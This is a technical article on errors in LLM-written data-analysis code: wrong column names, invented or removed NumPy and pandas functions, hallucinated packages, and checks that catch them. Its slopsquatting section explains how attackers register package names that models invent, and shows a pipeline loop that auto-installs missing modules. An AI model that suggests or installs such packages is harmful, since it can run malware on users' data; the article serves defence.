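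The labels are approximate. One of the researchers reviewed 30 attempts and agreed fully with GPT-5 on 20 of them. When GPT-5.4 labelled the attempts again, faulty implementation fell to 44% and wrong plans rose to 42%. The share for wrong data barely changed, at 13%, so the finding that agents usually locate the right columns seems fairly reliable.

These models may still invent column names, because the labels cover only wrong final answers, not mistakes that the agent fixed along the way. The agents made between 13 and 30 tool calls per question on average, so an agent that wrote a missing column could see the exception and correct itself. The researchers also deliberately made the data hard to use by corrupting identifiers and hiding values in free text, which increases the share of other failures.

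This also makes it hard to measure progress since ARCADE. PaChiNCo's 35% is a share of wrong programs from a model that could not run its code, while Ma and colleagues' 11% is a share of wrong answers after many chances to correct. Harikumar's percentages are shares of failed tasks. Neither 2026 paper counts failures by exception type, so they don't show whether `KeyError` is still the most common exception on a first attempt.

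### What a schema in the prompt prevents

When Yin and colleagues removed the description of the tables' columns from PaChiNCo's prompts in ARCADE, the share of new problems solved within 30 attempts fell from 48.6% to 37.2%. On problems from existing public notebooks, it fell only from 78.3% to 75.5%. Those problems were easier, and the model may have seen similar notebooks in training.

An agent can look up the columns itself, so it depends less on the prompt. Ma and colleagues ran their benchmark with two kinds of help, a description of the databases with their schemas and a file of hints about problems in the data. They then removed the hints, and finally both:

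| Model | Description and hints | Description only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the description. Without it, accuracy fell by 3, 1 and 7 percentage points, and the smaller differences may be due to chance. The agents also made between 4.5 and 8.9 more tool calls per question, largely to find out what the databases contained. Leaving out the schema therefore mostly adds steps for an agent, but it can prevent a model that must write its program in one attempt from getting the answer.

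Even with a complete list of columns, a model can choose the wrong one. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 how the variance of resting blood pressure differed between levels of heart disease severity. The prompt listed all 14 columns, including `ca` and `num`, and GPT-4 wrote:

```python
result = df.groupby('ca')['trestbps'].var()
```

The column `ca` exists, but it holds the number of major blood vessels visible in a scan, and the diagnosis is in `num`. The code that groups by `ca` runs and returns a table of variances for the wrong groups. After the researchers added a one-line description of each of the two columns, GPT-4 grouped by `num`.

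Ye and colleagues sort typical failures into eight kinds, only one of which, hallucination, involves things that don't exist. The others include choosing an existing column that is the wrong one, using the wrong operation (such as adding up values when the question asks for a count), confusing a column labelled `Average` with an instruction to compute an average, and assuming the wrong date format.

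They did not measure how common each of these kinds is. They had GPT-3.5 sort the WikiSQL errors into a different set of eight classes, and missing columns could fall into at least three of them: references to nonexistent columns, incorrect column names in conditions, and "key not found" errors. The results therefore cannot show how many missing-column errors remained when the prompt listed the real columns.

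Column names and types also don't show how the values are formatted. Three participants in Chopra and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT to convert a text column to dates, and its code assumed that the day came first. The values looked like `2020-07-31T23:59:51.000`, so the code raised an exception. ChatGPT corrected the code once it had the error message or an example value. Sample values in the schema would have shown the format from the start, although a few samples can miss values in a different format further down the table.

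The schema in the prompt describes the table as it was when the pipeline wrote the prompt, so after a `rename` or `groupby` it can list labels that no longer work. An agent can avoid this problem by printing `df.columns` after each change and reading the output before it writes the next step. Printing doesn't help when the model writes the whole program at once, because the model has already written the lines that depend on the column names before the `print` call runs.

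## Library functions, arguments and packages that do not exist

A model has to supply library names from its training, because the schema in a prompt doesn't cover them. A library call may fail because the name never existed, because it belongs to a different library, or because a newer release removed it. Nonexistent packages are also a security risk, since an attacker can publish malware under a name that models tend to invent.

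### Invented, borrowed and removed names

| Line that fails | What is wrong with the name | Line that works |
|---|---|---|
| `pd.read_exel('orders.xlsx')` | Never existed | `pd.read_excel('orders.xlsx')` |
| `df.groupby('region', sorted=False)` | Argument never existed | `df.groupby('region', sort=False)` |
| `df.group_by('region')` | Belongs to Polars, another table library | `df.groupby('region')` |
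| `np.float_('3.5')` | Real until NumPy 2.0 | `np.float64('3.5')` |

Invented names often look sensible. Python has a built-in function called `sorted`, so `sorted=False` is a reasonable guess, but the pandas argument is `sort`. Models can also easily borrow a name from another library, because libraries that do similar work use similar names. Polars code, for example, looks much like pandas code.

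A function name borrowed from another library can also become valid when a later version adds it. Polars code refers to a column as `pl.col('rev_usd')`. The same call in pandas, `pd.col('rev_usd')`, failed until pandas 3.0 added the function, according to *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026).

The error message usually doesn't show why a name is missing. Pandas raises an `AttributeError` with the same wording for a dataframe method that never existed, one from Polars and one that pandas has removed. The main exception is NumPy, which has special messages for removed names.

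### Removals in NumPy 2.0 and pandas 3.0

NumPy 2.0 came out in June 2024 and was the library's first major release since 2006. It cut the number of names that code can reach directly through `np.` by about 10%. Many of these were second spellings of something that still exists:

| Removed | Replacement |
|---|---|
| `np.float_` | `np.float64` |
| `np.unicode_` | `np.str_` |
| `np.NaN` | `np.nan` |
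| `np.Inf` | `np.inf` |
| `np.round_` | `np.round` |

Suppose a user wants the average order value, treating zeros as missing. The expression `df['rev_usd'].replace(0, np.NaN).mean()` works under NumPy 1.26 but raises an `AttributeError` under 2.0. Writing `np.nan` instead of `np.NaN` makes it work under both.

Other replacements exist only in newer versions. NumPy 2.0 deprecated `np.trapz`, which computes the area under a curve, in favour of `np.trapezoid`. A deprecated function still works, usually with a warning, but its maintainers plan to remove it. Code that uses `np.trapezoid` fails under NumPy 1.26, which doesn't have it.

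pandas removed names in both of its last two major releases. The best-known removal in pandas 2.0, from April 2023, is `df.append`, which `pd.concat` replaces. pandas 3.0, released on 21 January 2026, removed many other names. Here is how several lines behave under three versions:

| Line of code | pandas 1.5 | pandas 2.2 | pandas 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `df.append(more_orders)` | Runs, with a warning | `AttributeError` | `AttributeError` |
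| `df.applymap(str)` | Runs | Runs, with a warning | `AttributeError` |
| `pd.value_counts(df['region'])` | Runs | Runs, with a warning | `AttributeError` |
| `df['rev_usd'].fillna(method='ffill')` | Runs | Runs, with a warning | `TypeError` |
| `pd.read_csv(path, delim_whitespace=True)` | Runs | Runs, with a warning | `TypeError` |
| `df.map(str)` | `AttributeError` | Runs | Runs |
| `pd.col('rev_usd')` | `AttributeError` | `AttributeError` | Runs |

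No single version runs all seven lines. Google Cloud's sandbox has pandas 2.2.3 and NumPy 2.1.3, so it would run `applymap` but fail on `np.float_`. The prompt may not mention either version.

An upgrade can also repair a program. In pandas 2, `fillna` with `inplace=True` returns `None`, so the second line here raises a `TypeError`:

```python
df = df.fillna(0, inplace=True)
print(df['rev_usd'].mean())
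```

In pandas 3.0, `fillna` and several similar methods return the table itself, and the program prints 140.0.

The most dangerous change involves no missing name at all. Suppose again that the customer returned order 2, so its revenue should be zero:

```python
df['rev_usd'][df['order_id'] == 2] = 0
print(df['rev_usd'].groupby(df['region']).mean().idxmax())
```

Under pandas 2.2 with default settings, the first line changes `df`, and the program prints the correct answer, S. Under pandas 3.0, `df['rev_usd']` always behaves as a copy, so assigning the zero does not change `df`, and the program prints N. Neither version raises an exception.

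pandas recommends upgrading to version 2.3 first and clearing all warnings before moving to 3.0. That works for a person who maintains a script. A pipeline that runs each generated program once and discards the warnings gets no such notice.

### Why models keep writing outdated names

After pandas removes a function, code published earlier still calls it. People used `applymap` for over a decade, while its replacement, `DataFrame.map`, dates only from 2023. A model trained on this code learns that `applymap` is a likely continuation, and nothing in the training process marks it as out of date. The problem extends to many other libraries. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) identified 830 deprecated functions, methods and classes with named replacements in 33 Python libraries.

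The problem can persist even when a model's training data is recent enough to include the new version. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It compared functions that had stayed the same across versions with "evolving" ones, which a release had added, removed or changed. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all did worse on evolving functions, even though their training data extended past the release of every version in the test. The gap grew towards the newest versions, while scores on unchanged functions stayed flat.

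The researchers attribute this to how much code for each version existed at the time of training. A new function may appear in the training data, but in far fewer examples than the old one. They inferred this without measuring those amounts directly, although the flat scores on unchanged functions rule out a general weakness on recent releases.

### How often models get the version wrong

*LibEvoBench* also separates invented names from outdated ones, which most benchmarks don't. In one of its tasks, the model fills in a missing library call, given the surrounding code, a description of the function and the required version. These are the results for evolving NumPy functions (a few answers fit none of the columns):

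| Model | Right function | Real function, but the wrong one | Function from another version | Function in no tracked version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 11.6% | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.8% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 57.0% | 26.9% | 2.5% | 13.0% |

Outdated function names are rare in this benchmark, at about 1% for most models. Cipollone and colleagues explain that models that don't know the right function tend to use common ones that exist in most versions. The benchmark covers the ten NumPy versions that public projects required most often, many of them several years old. Old names often still work in those versions, so the rate could be higher in a sandbox with the latest release.

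Arguments go out of date more often. When the models had to list all the arguments of a NumPy function for a given version, 4.0% of the arguments GPT-5.5 listed belonged to another version and 6.1% to no version. For GPT-4.1, the shares were 6.9% and 11.2%. When the models wrote a call, only about 2% of arguments came from another version, probably because a call needs only some of a function's arguments. Some of the arguments that matched no version may be valid, because certain functions accept arguments that their definitions don't list.

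Putting the version number in the prompt barely helped. Accuracy was almost unchanged when the models answered without extended reasoning, and with reasoning it rose by between 1.7 and 2.8 percentage points on evolving PyTorch functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch prompts, each of which stated the version, but never used it.

Tests that run the code give much lower success rates. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems about changes in 26 Python libraries, each with a required library version and tests. The best models of the time, including o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved between 48% and 51% on the first attempt. The library versions dated from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen code for them.

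Not all of the failed programs contained nonexistent names. In one example, GPT-4o mini used the argument `bw` for a plot in seaborn, a charting library, although version 0.13.0 had deprecated it in favour of two others. The error came from the benchmark's test, which rejected the old argument. The failure rate therefore includes deprecated names and wrong results as well as calls that cannot run. The models are also old, so the figures are weaker evidence of the problem's current size than of its difficulty.

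Including documentation in the prompt helps more than giving a version number. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 library changes made after the models were trained, including changes in NumPy 2.0 to 2.2 and pandas 2.2. When the prompt had only a short description of the change, 75% of programs made some use of the change, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, 93% made some use of it, and 66% of those ran.

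The models had more trouble with changes to existing functions than with replacements of removed ones. Even with documentation, only 58% of the programs that used a changed function ran, possibly because the models recognized the function's name and used its old arguments. All 11 models were old and most were small. For GPT-4o mini, the strongest of them, 77% of programs ran across all types of change.

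### Requests for things that do not exist

In these tests, the library always has a function that does the job. Dasu and colleagues instead wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy, some because the task is mathematically impossible and others because the request names a package, language feature, version or other thing that doesn't exist. They gave these requests, along with 91 similar ones that do have a solution, to 17 models whose weights anyone can download.

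Across all models, Dasu and colleagues counted 54% of responses to the impossible requests as hallucinations. In another 31%, the model refused or explained the problem. The remaining 15% were legitimate answers, such as code that corrected a misspelled package name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so overcaution does not explain their refusals.

Larger models did better, but much more so on impossible tasks than on nonexistent things:

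| Model size | All impossible requests | Impossible tasks | Nonexistent packages and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 51% | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 40% | 32% | 61% |

A plausible explanation is that a model can learn general principles that rule out an impossible algorithm, but it cannot infer from any principle whether a package called `dotenv-vault-lite` exists. The package does not exist, yet 16 of the 17 models wrote code for it. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip.

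JavaScript packages had the highest hallucination rate, at 94%. For Python packages, the rate was 63% overall and 50% for the five largest models. Misspelled names of real packages misled the models only 14% of the time. The rate also varied with wording, from 64% for requests phrased as internal documentation to 43% for requests from someone learning the language.

Because these prompts contain the false name, the percentages apply to cases where a user, a colleague's note or an outdated tutorial has already introduced the mistake, not to ordinary work. On the solvable requests, which are closer to normal use, the same models hallucinated 5% of the time. On ordinary programming problems that need libraries, Miranda-Pena and colleagues found nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses.

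The comparison by size calls for caution for other reasons too. The researchers ran models of up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form that can lower quality, and larger ones at full precision. The trend for nonexistent packages and features falls just short of statistical significance. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The test included no closed models, so its results are weak evidence about the leading commercial ones.

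About 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent things would not have stopped a program. In these cases, the model wrote ordinary code with real libraries and attached the fictional name to it, for example in a comment. Neither an import error nor a package registry search would expose this.

### Invented packages

An invented function makes a program fail, but an invented package can also let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Python's main package registry, PyPI, lets anyone with an email address publish a package under an unused name, and doesn't review first uploads. An attacker can ask popular models many programming questions, collect the package names they invent, and publish malware under those names. Anyone who then follows a model's advice and runs `pip install` with one of those names installs the malware.

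This attack is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

The standard measurement comes from Spracklen and colleagues' *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), which analysed 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *PackMonitor* (2026) quotes that study's combined figure of 19.7%, which greatly overstates the problem for the commercial models of that time.

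Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with the same prompts on five newer models and found that the gap between open and commercial models had disappeared. Nonexistent packages accounted for between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions, with DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, at 4.8%. For Python alone, the range was 4.4% to 6.0%. The prompts cover programming in general, and the rate is probably lower for data analysis, which relies heavily on a few well-known packages.

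Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some correct imports as nonexistent packages. The name in an `import` line can differ from the package's name on PyPI. For example, code imports `sklearn`, but the package is `scikit-learn`.

The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 of them for Python. One malicious package under such a name could therefore reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages was malware, and another was empty. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some to protect the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

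These figures leave out wrong names that already belong to another package, because Churilov counts a name as invented only if no package had it when the model wrote the code. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer, and half of the package names it flagged as hallucinations were already on PyPI. These were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, with names such as `pil` and `faiss`, so checking that a package exists would not catch them.

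### How an automatic repair installs the attacker's package

A person might notice an odd package name before installing it. An automatic pipeline might contain something like this:

```python
try:
    exec(code)
except ModuleNotFoundError as e:
    subprocess.run(['pip', 'install', e.name])
```

The exception's `name` attribute holds the name of the missing module. If the model imported a module that does not exist, the last line requests a package with that name from PyPI. Normally there is none, so the installation fails harmlessly. If an attacker has registered the name, the pipeline downloads the attacker's package and may run its code during installation. The sandbox may protect the rest of the system, but the attacker's code can still read the user's uploaded data and, with network access, send it elsewhere.

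This loop is unsafe even when the model's code is correct. If `sklearn` is missing, the loop requests a package called `sklearn` instead of `scikit-learn` and gets whatever the registry has under that name.

The simplest defence is a fixed set of installed libraries. Google Cloud's sandbox works this way, so an invented import there produces only a `ModuleNotFoundError`. Most questions about a table need little beyond pandas and NumPy, so the restriction rules out few analyses. Fixing the library versions also lets developers put the matching documentation in the prompt. Whoever builds the sandbox still has to choose its packages carefully, because a list copied from a model's suggestions could include malware.

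If users need more libraries, the pipeline can install packages from an allowlist, a list that someone has approved in advance:

```python
ALLOWED = {
    'sklearn': 'scikit-learn==1.6.1',
    'statsmodels': 'statsmodels==0.14.4',
}
```

The list maps each import name to the right package and version. If the missing module isn't on the list, the pipeline installs nothing and reports the error. Someone has to maintain the list, but the pipeline no longer installs a package just because a stranger has registered its name.

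Cutting off the sandbox's network access blocks the attack by stopping `pip` from downloading packages from PyPI. It also stops malicious code that got in some other way from sending the data out. But legitimate code can't fetch anything either, such as exchange rates from a website, so the user has to upload all the data beforehand.

*PackMonitor* proposes monitoring the model's output during generation to prevent invented package names. Any such method needs a list of valid names. The full list of PyPI packages would be a poor choice because it includes the lookalikes that Raj and Sahu found, and an attacker can add a name to it at any time.

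## Checking the code before it runs

A list of valid names can catch invented functions as well as invented packages. Software can look up each name in the model's code and reject the program before anything runs. This is a static check, which inspects the code's text or structure without executing it. It can cover every line and report all the missing names at once, whereas a run stops at the first one it reaches.

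Because a static check covers every line, including lines that don't run, it can also reject programs that work. A strict check would reject the earlier program, which prints the right answer because Python skips the only line that mentions the nonexistent `revenue` column.

### Looking up a function in the installed library

Suppose the model writes this code to load the orders from a spreadsheet:

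```python
import pandas as pd
df = pd.read_exel('orders.xlsx')
```

A check on the second line takes five steps:

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree, a nested structure that shows how the parts of the program fit together. Python's `ast` module does this. The tree contains a call to `read_exel`, an attribute of `pd`.
2. Resolve the alias. The import line makes `pd` another name for pandas, so the full name is `pandas.read_exel`.
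3. List the names that the installed library really has. `dir(pd)` returns them, including `read_csv` and `read_excel`.
4. Compare. The list has no `read_exel`, so the check reports an error.
5. Propose the nearest match, usually the name that takes the fewest single-letter changes to reach. Adding one letter gives `read_excel`.

The list comes from the sandbox's copy of pandas, so the check accepts `pd.col` under pandas 3.0 and rejects it under 2.2. Step 3 has to import the library, which runs the library's code but not the model's.

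*Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works this way and also edits the code. It adds missing imports and applies a few context-based rules, such as replacing `pd.read_excel` with `pd.read_csv` when the file name ends in `.csv`.

They tested it on 200 short programs that they had obtained by prompting GPT-5, of which 161 contained a hallucination and 39 were clean. The tool found 141 of the 161, repaired 124 and raised no false alarms. Checking all 200 took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop. The results varied by library:

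| Library | Hallucinations found | Hallucinations repaired |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 100% | 93.8% |
| requests | 100% | 93.9% |
| json | 100% | 81.2% |
| pandas | 85.1% | 56.2% |
| matplotlib | 72.2% | 65.5% |

These figures probably overstate how well the tool works. The researchers chose hallucinations of the kinds it targets, and 48 of the 161 were only missing imports, nearly all of which it fixed. Invented arguments are the paper's first example of the problem, but they aren't among the three main categories in the test. The 39 clean programs are too few to rule out false alarms. A checker that wrongly flagged 7% of correct programs would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 39.

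The list of real names can also come from official documentation, as in *Hallucination Inspector* (2026). This check works without installing the library, but the documentation has to match the library version in the sandbox.

### When the nearest spelling is the wrong function

Some of the failed repairs fixed the spelling and left the wrong function. In one program, the task called for an average and the model had written `np.arrya`. The tool changed it to `np.array`, but the right function was `np.mean`. On the five orders, the three versions behave like this:

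```python
print(np.arrya(df['rev_usd']))  # AttributeError
print(np.array(df['rev_usd']))  # [100 300  50 150 100]
print(np.mean(df['rev_usd']))   # 140.0
```

The repair replaced an exception with a wrong answer, which is worse, because an automatic pipeline notices the exception.

Replacing an unknown name with its nearest match can also fail when the model borrows the name from another language. SQL uses `avg` for the average, so a model might write `df['rev_usd'].avg()`. The pandas method with the closest spelling is `agg`, which applies whatever function the code passes to it, but the correct method is `mean`. It is therefore safer to show the model the nearest match as a suggestion than to edit the code automatically.

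When a library removes names, someone can list the correct replacements in advance. Astral's *numpy2-deprecation (NPY201)* describes a rule of this kind in Ruff, a program that flags questionable Python code. The rule flags all the names removed in NumPy 2.0 and can automatically replace many of them, for example `np.float_` with `np.float64`. It also replaces `np.PINF`, an old name for infinity, with `np.inf`. A case-sensitive comparison of spellings would not connect those two, because it would find no letters in common between `PINF` and `inf`. The rule is reliable because it covers only one release of one library.

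### Type checkers

A syntax tree shows that a program calls a method of `cv`, but not what `cv` is. To check that the method exists, software has to work out what kind of object `cv` holds. Type checkers such as mypy and Pyright do this, and programmers have long used them on their own code.

A type checker usually gets its knowledge of a library from stubs, files that list the library's functions, arguments and types without the working code. Pyrefly's *import resolution* gives pandas-stubs, the stub package for pandas, as an example. According to mypy's *Error codes enabled by default*, mypy has a check for four of the five kinds of nonexistent name:

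| Kind | Line of code | mypy's error code |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | `print(avg_revenue)` | `name-defined` |
| Function | `pd.read_exel('orders.xlsx')` | `attr-defined` |
| Argument | `CountVectorizer(punctuation_pattern='x')` | `call-arg` |
| Package | `import numpy_indexd` | `import-not-found` |
| Column | `df['revenue']` | None |

(`CountVectorizer` is a tool for counting words in the scikit-learn library.)

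These checks work only if mypy has the stubs. Without them, mypy reports the missing stubs at the import line and then gives the library the type `Any`, which accepts every attribute, so the misspelled `pd.read_exel` passes. Models also often leave out type annotations, the optional notes that state each argument's type, and by default mypy skips the body of any function without them.

Pyright is less restrictive on both points. It checks functions without annotations (Python Developer Tooling Handbook, *pyright*), and it can read a library's source code if there are no stubs (Pyright, *import resolution*).

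Khati and colleagues argue that checkers like mypy often fail to detect that a call such as `pd.read_exel` doesn't exist. With stubs installed, the `attr-defined` check should catch this error. The paper doesn't report running mypy or Pyright on its 200 programs, so the claim needs to be tested elsewhere.

### How many inventions the type checkers caught

Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran mypy and Pyright on code that six models had written for three benchmarks: DS-1000, ODEX (945 problems posed in four languages) and BigCodeBench (1,140 problems that use 139 libraries). They also tested a grammar, which is a set of rules they generated from the libraries' documentation. For comparison, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether each program would run.

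The models were Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemma2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B. The newest, Qwen3 8B, dates from April 2025, so the results are outdated as a measure of models' error rates. They are still more useful as a test of the tools.

Recall here is the share of programs with a nonexistent library feature that a tool flagged. It varied widely between models:

| Tool | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
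|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Pyright flagged most of the models' hallucinations on DS-1000, the benchmark closest to data analysis, but far fewer on BigCodeBench. The rates were 85% and 24% for Claude 3, 84% and 24% for GPT-4, and 75% and 14% for GPT-3.5. The claim that type checkers often miss nonexistent functions therefore fits the BigCodeBench results but not the DS-1000 results. Mypy flagged very few hallucinations on BigCodeBench, perhaps partly because its tasks require functions and mypy by default skips functions without type annotations.

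Even the high figures are too generous, because a tool can flag a bad program for the wrong reason. The researchers inspected 200 of the failures on each benchmark by hand, taken from four of the models, and judged which ones a static check could plausibly catch:

| Benchmark | Flagged by mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Catchable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
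| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column estimates how much static checks could catch at best, and the tools caught far less. Much of the gap comes from the difficulty of tracking how a value changes as the program runs. For instance, `df['rev_usd'].unique()` works because a single column has a `unique` method, but `df[['rev_usd']].unique()` fails because the double brackets return a dataframe, which has no such method. A checker has to keep track of whether a value is a column or a dataframe through every later line.

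Other failures can't be found by reading the code because they depend on the data, as when a column mixes numbers and text. But the upper limits on what these checks can catch are probably too low for names the model invented, because more than a third of the failures in the ODEX and BigCodeBench samples came from unclear requests. For example, a prompt might say "dataset", so the model writes code for a dataframe, but the test supplies a NumPy array.

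False alarms were common too. Half of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged on DS-1000, and about two thirds of those it flagged on BigCodeBench, contained no error. A pipeline that rejected every flagged program would throw away a lot of code that runs. The checks are fast, though, taking roughly one second per program for mypy and 2.5 for Pyright.

### Share of responses or share of errors

How much a perfect check for nonexistent library features could improve the answers depends on how common those features are. The paper's abstract gives a misleading range of 8.1% to 40% of responses. In the paper's tables, 8.1% is GPT-4's figure on DS-1000, and it is a share of the programs that had errors, not of all responses. By that measure, the range across models and benchmarks is 8.1% to 44.9%. The tables give the share of all responses only for the three small open models, where it ranges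 from 5.4% to 22.2%.

The two measures are easy to convert. On BigCodeBench, 49.4% of Gemma2 2B's programs failed to run, and 44.9% of those failures involved a nonexistent feature:

$$0.494 \times 0.449 \approx 0.222$$

This matches the 22.2% in the table of responses. For GPT-4 on DS-1000, 23.2% of programs failed to run. The abstract's lower figure, 8.1%, is a share of those failures, which is about 1.9% of all responses. Reading it as a share of all responses therefore overstates the rate by a factor of about four.

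GPT-4 got 52.3% of the DS-1000 problems wrong. Removing every nonexistent library feature from its code could have lowered that figure by at most about 2 percentage points. This limit would be higher if it also covered missing columns and undefined variables.

### Repairing the programs

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also tried to repair the programs that had failed when run. They gave o3-mini the code and asked for a fix, with or without a report from a type checker. These are the results for Claude 3's programs on DS-1000:

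| Repair method | Execution rate | Correct answers (pass@1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 42.7% |
| o3-mini alone | 82.3% | 44.3% |
| o3-mini with mypy's report | 80.0% | 43.7% |
| o3-mini with Pyright's report | 80.3% | 44.3% |

With o3-mini alone, 92 more programs per thousand ran, but only 16 more were correct, so about five in six of the programs that newly ran gave a wrong answer. The type checkers' reports did not help either.

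Repairs worked better on ODEX. With Pyright's report, the execution rate for GPT-4's programs rose from 57.0% to 68.1% and pass@1 from 35.2% to 43.2%, so most of the programs that the repairs got running were also correct. But o3-mini alone reached the same pass@1, so some of these gains may come from having a newer model rewrite the code, especially for the small models. On BigCodeBench, for example, o3-mini raised Gemma2 2B's pass@1 from 10% to 20%.

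### Restricting the model while it writes

Software can stop a model from writing an invalid name as it generates code, rather than checking the code afterward. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in constrained generation, software rules out the tokens that would break a grammar. If the grammar allows only real NumPy names after `np.`, the model cannot write `np.linear_regression`.

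Miranda-Pena and colleagues used their grammar this way on the three small models, because the method needs access to the token probabilities. The results were mixed:

| Benchmark | Model | Responses with nonexistent features | Correct answers (pass@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Gemma2 2B | 10.4% → 12.6% | 5.9% → 6.3% |
| DS-1000 | Granite 3B | 10.4% → 6.7% | 8.9% → 6.5% |
| DS-1000 | Qwen3 8B | 6.7% → 6.6% | 34.2% → 29.9% |
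| ODEX | Gemma2 2B | 5.4% → 4.8% | 23.5% → 20.8% |
| ODEX | Granite 3B | 8.9% → 8.2% | 18.0% → 18.6% |
| ODEX | Qwen3 8B | 6.0% → 4.4% | 33.2% → 28.3% |
| BigCodeBench | Gemma2 2B | 22.2% → 18.1% | 10.0% → 11.5% |
| BigCodeBench | Granite 3B | 18.4% → 21.2% | 16.0% → 12.7% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen3 8B | 7.6% → 8.2% | 40.9% → 38.5% |

Nonexistent features became rarer in six of the nine cases, but accuracy also fell in six. Qwen3 8B, the strongest of the three models, lost accuracy on every benchmark. The average response time rose from 22 seconds to about 35.

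Some invented names still got through because the grammar covers only calls that start with a library's name or alias, not calls such as `CountVectorizer(...)` after a `from ... import` line. Accuracy fell partly because the documentation is incomplete, so the grammar also blocks some valid code. Blocking a wrong name also doesn't make the model choose the right one. In one example, which asked for a horizontal stem plot (a chart that draws a line to each data point), the unrestricted model used a nonexistent argument. The restricted model used arguments that exist, but its plot was still wrong.

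This is weak evidence against constrained generation in general, since it comes from one grammar and three small models. A grammar built from complete information about the libraries might do better.

### Why column names need the schema

None of these tools would flag `df['revenue']` if the table had no such column. An ordinary type checker treats a column name only as text in square brackets, as *Safe-DS* (2023) points out. The pandas stubs describe what every dataframe can do, but a particular table's columns are in the data file. mypy can check the keys of a Python dictionary if the programmer declares them in the code, but pandas has no standard equivalent for columns.

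Some newer type checkers track column names. Pyrefly's *DataFrames* describes an experimental feature that reports unknown columns in Polars tables. It doesn't report them in pandas tables, because pandas code can add a column whose name is known only when the program runs. Pyrefly also doesn't open data files, so it can't check the columns of a table loaded from a CSV file unless the programmer lists them.

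A data-analysis pipeline is better placed, because it already has the schema for its prompt. It can give the same list to a checker. A minimal version takes a few lines:

```python
import ast

columns = {'order_id', 'region', 'rev_usd'}
for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(code)):
    if (isinstance(node, ast.Subscript)
            and isinstance(node.value, ast.Name)
            and node.value.id == 'df'
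            and isinstance(node.slice, ast.Constant)
            and node.slice.value not in columns):
        print(node.lineno, node.slice.value)
```

This looks for `df` followed by a literal name in square brackets and prints each name that the schema lacks, with its line number. It catches `df['revenue']`, but it goes wrong as soon as the program changes the table:

```python
df['net'] = df['rev_usd'] * 0.9
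df = df.rename(columns={'region': 'area'})
print(df['net'].groupby(df['region']).mean())
```

The minimal check complains about `net`, which the first line creates, and accepts `region`, which no longer exists on the third. A better checker goes through the program in order and updates its list of columns:

| Point in the program | Columns |
|---|---|
| Start | `order_id`, `region`, `rev_usd` |
| After line 1 | `order_id`, `region`, `rev_usd`, `net` |
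| After line 2 | `order_id`, `area`, `rev_usd`, `net` |

On line 3 it finds `net` and reports `region` as missing. The general technique, abstract interpretation, works through a program using descriptions of the data instead of the data itself. *Enabling Type Checking on Columns in Data Frame Libraries by Abstract Interpretation* applied it to pandas in 2022 with a prototype called PDChecker. The technique can be fast. A tool for R, described in *Inferring the Shape of Data Frames in R Programs using Abstract Interpretation* (2026), took 163 milliseconds per script to infer the columns and the number of rows, or 826 milliseconds including the preparatory steps.

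Several pandas tools work this way. Hruby's Pandalyzer reads the structure of the input tables from a configuration file, which a pipeline could generate from its schema. typedframes accepts a declared schema or infers the columns from the list in a `read_csv` call. The error message from frame-check lists the columns that do exist, which pandas leaves out of its `KeyError`. That list would help a model repair the code.

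A column checker can catch mistakes that raise no exception. If code calls `rename` on a column that doesn't exist, pandas ignores the mistake, but typedframes' *AST Method Matrix* lists it as an error.

The hard cases are columns whose names come from the data:

```python
wide = df.pivot(index='order_id', columns='region', values='rev_usd')
print(wide['N'].sum())
```

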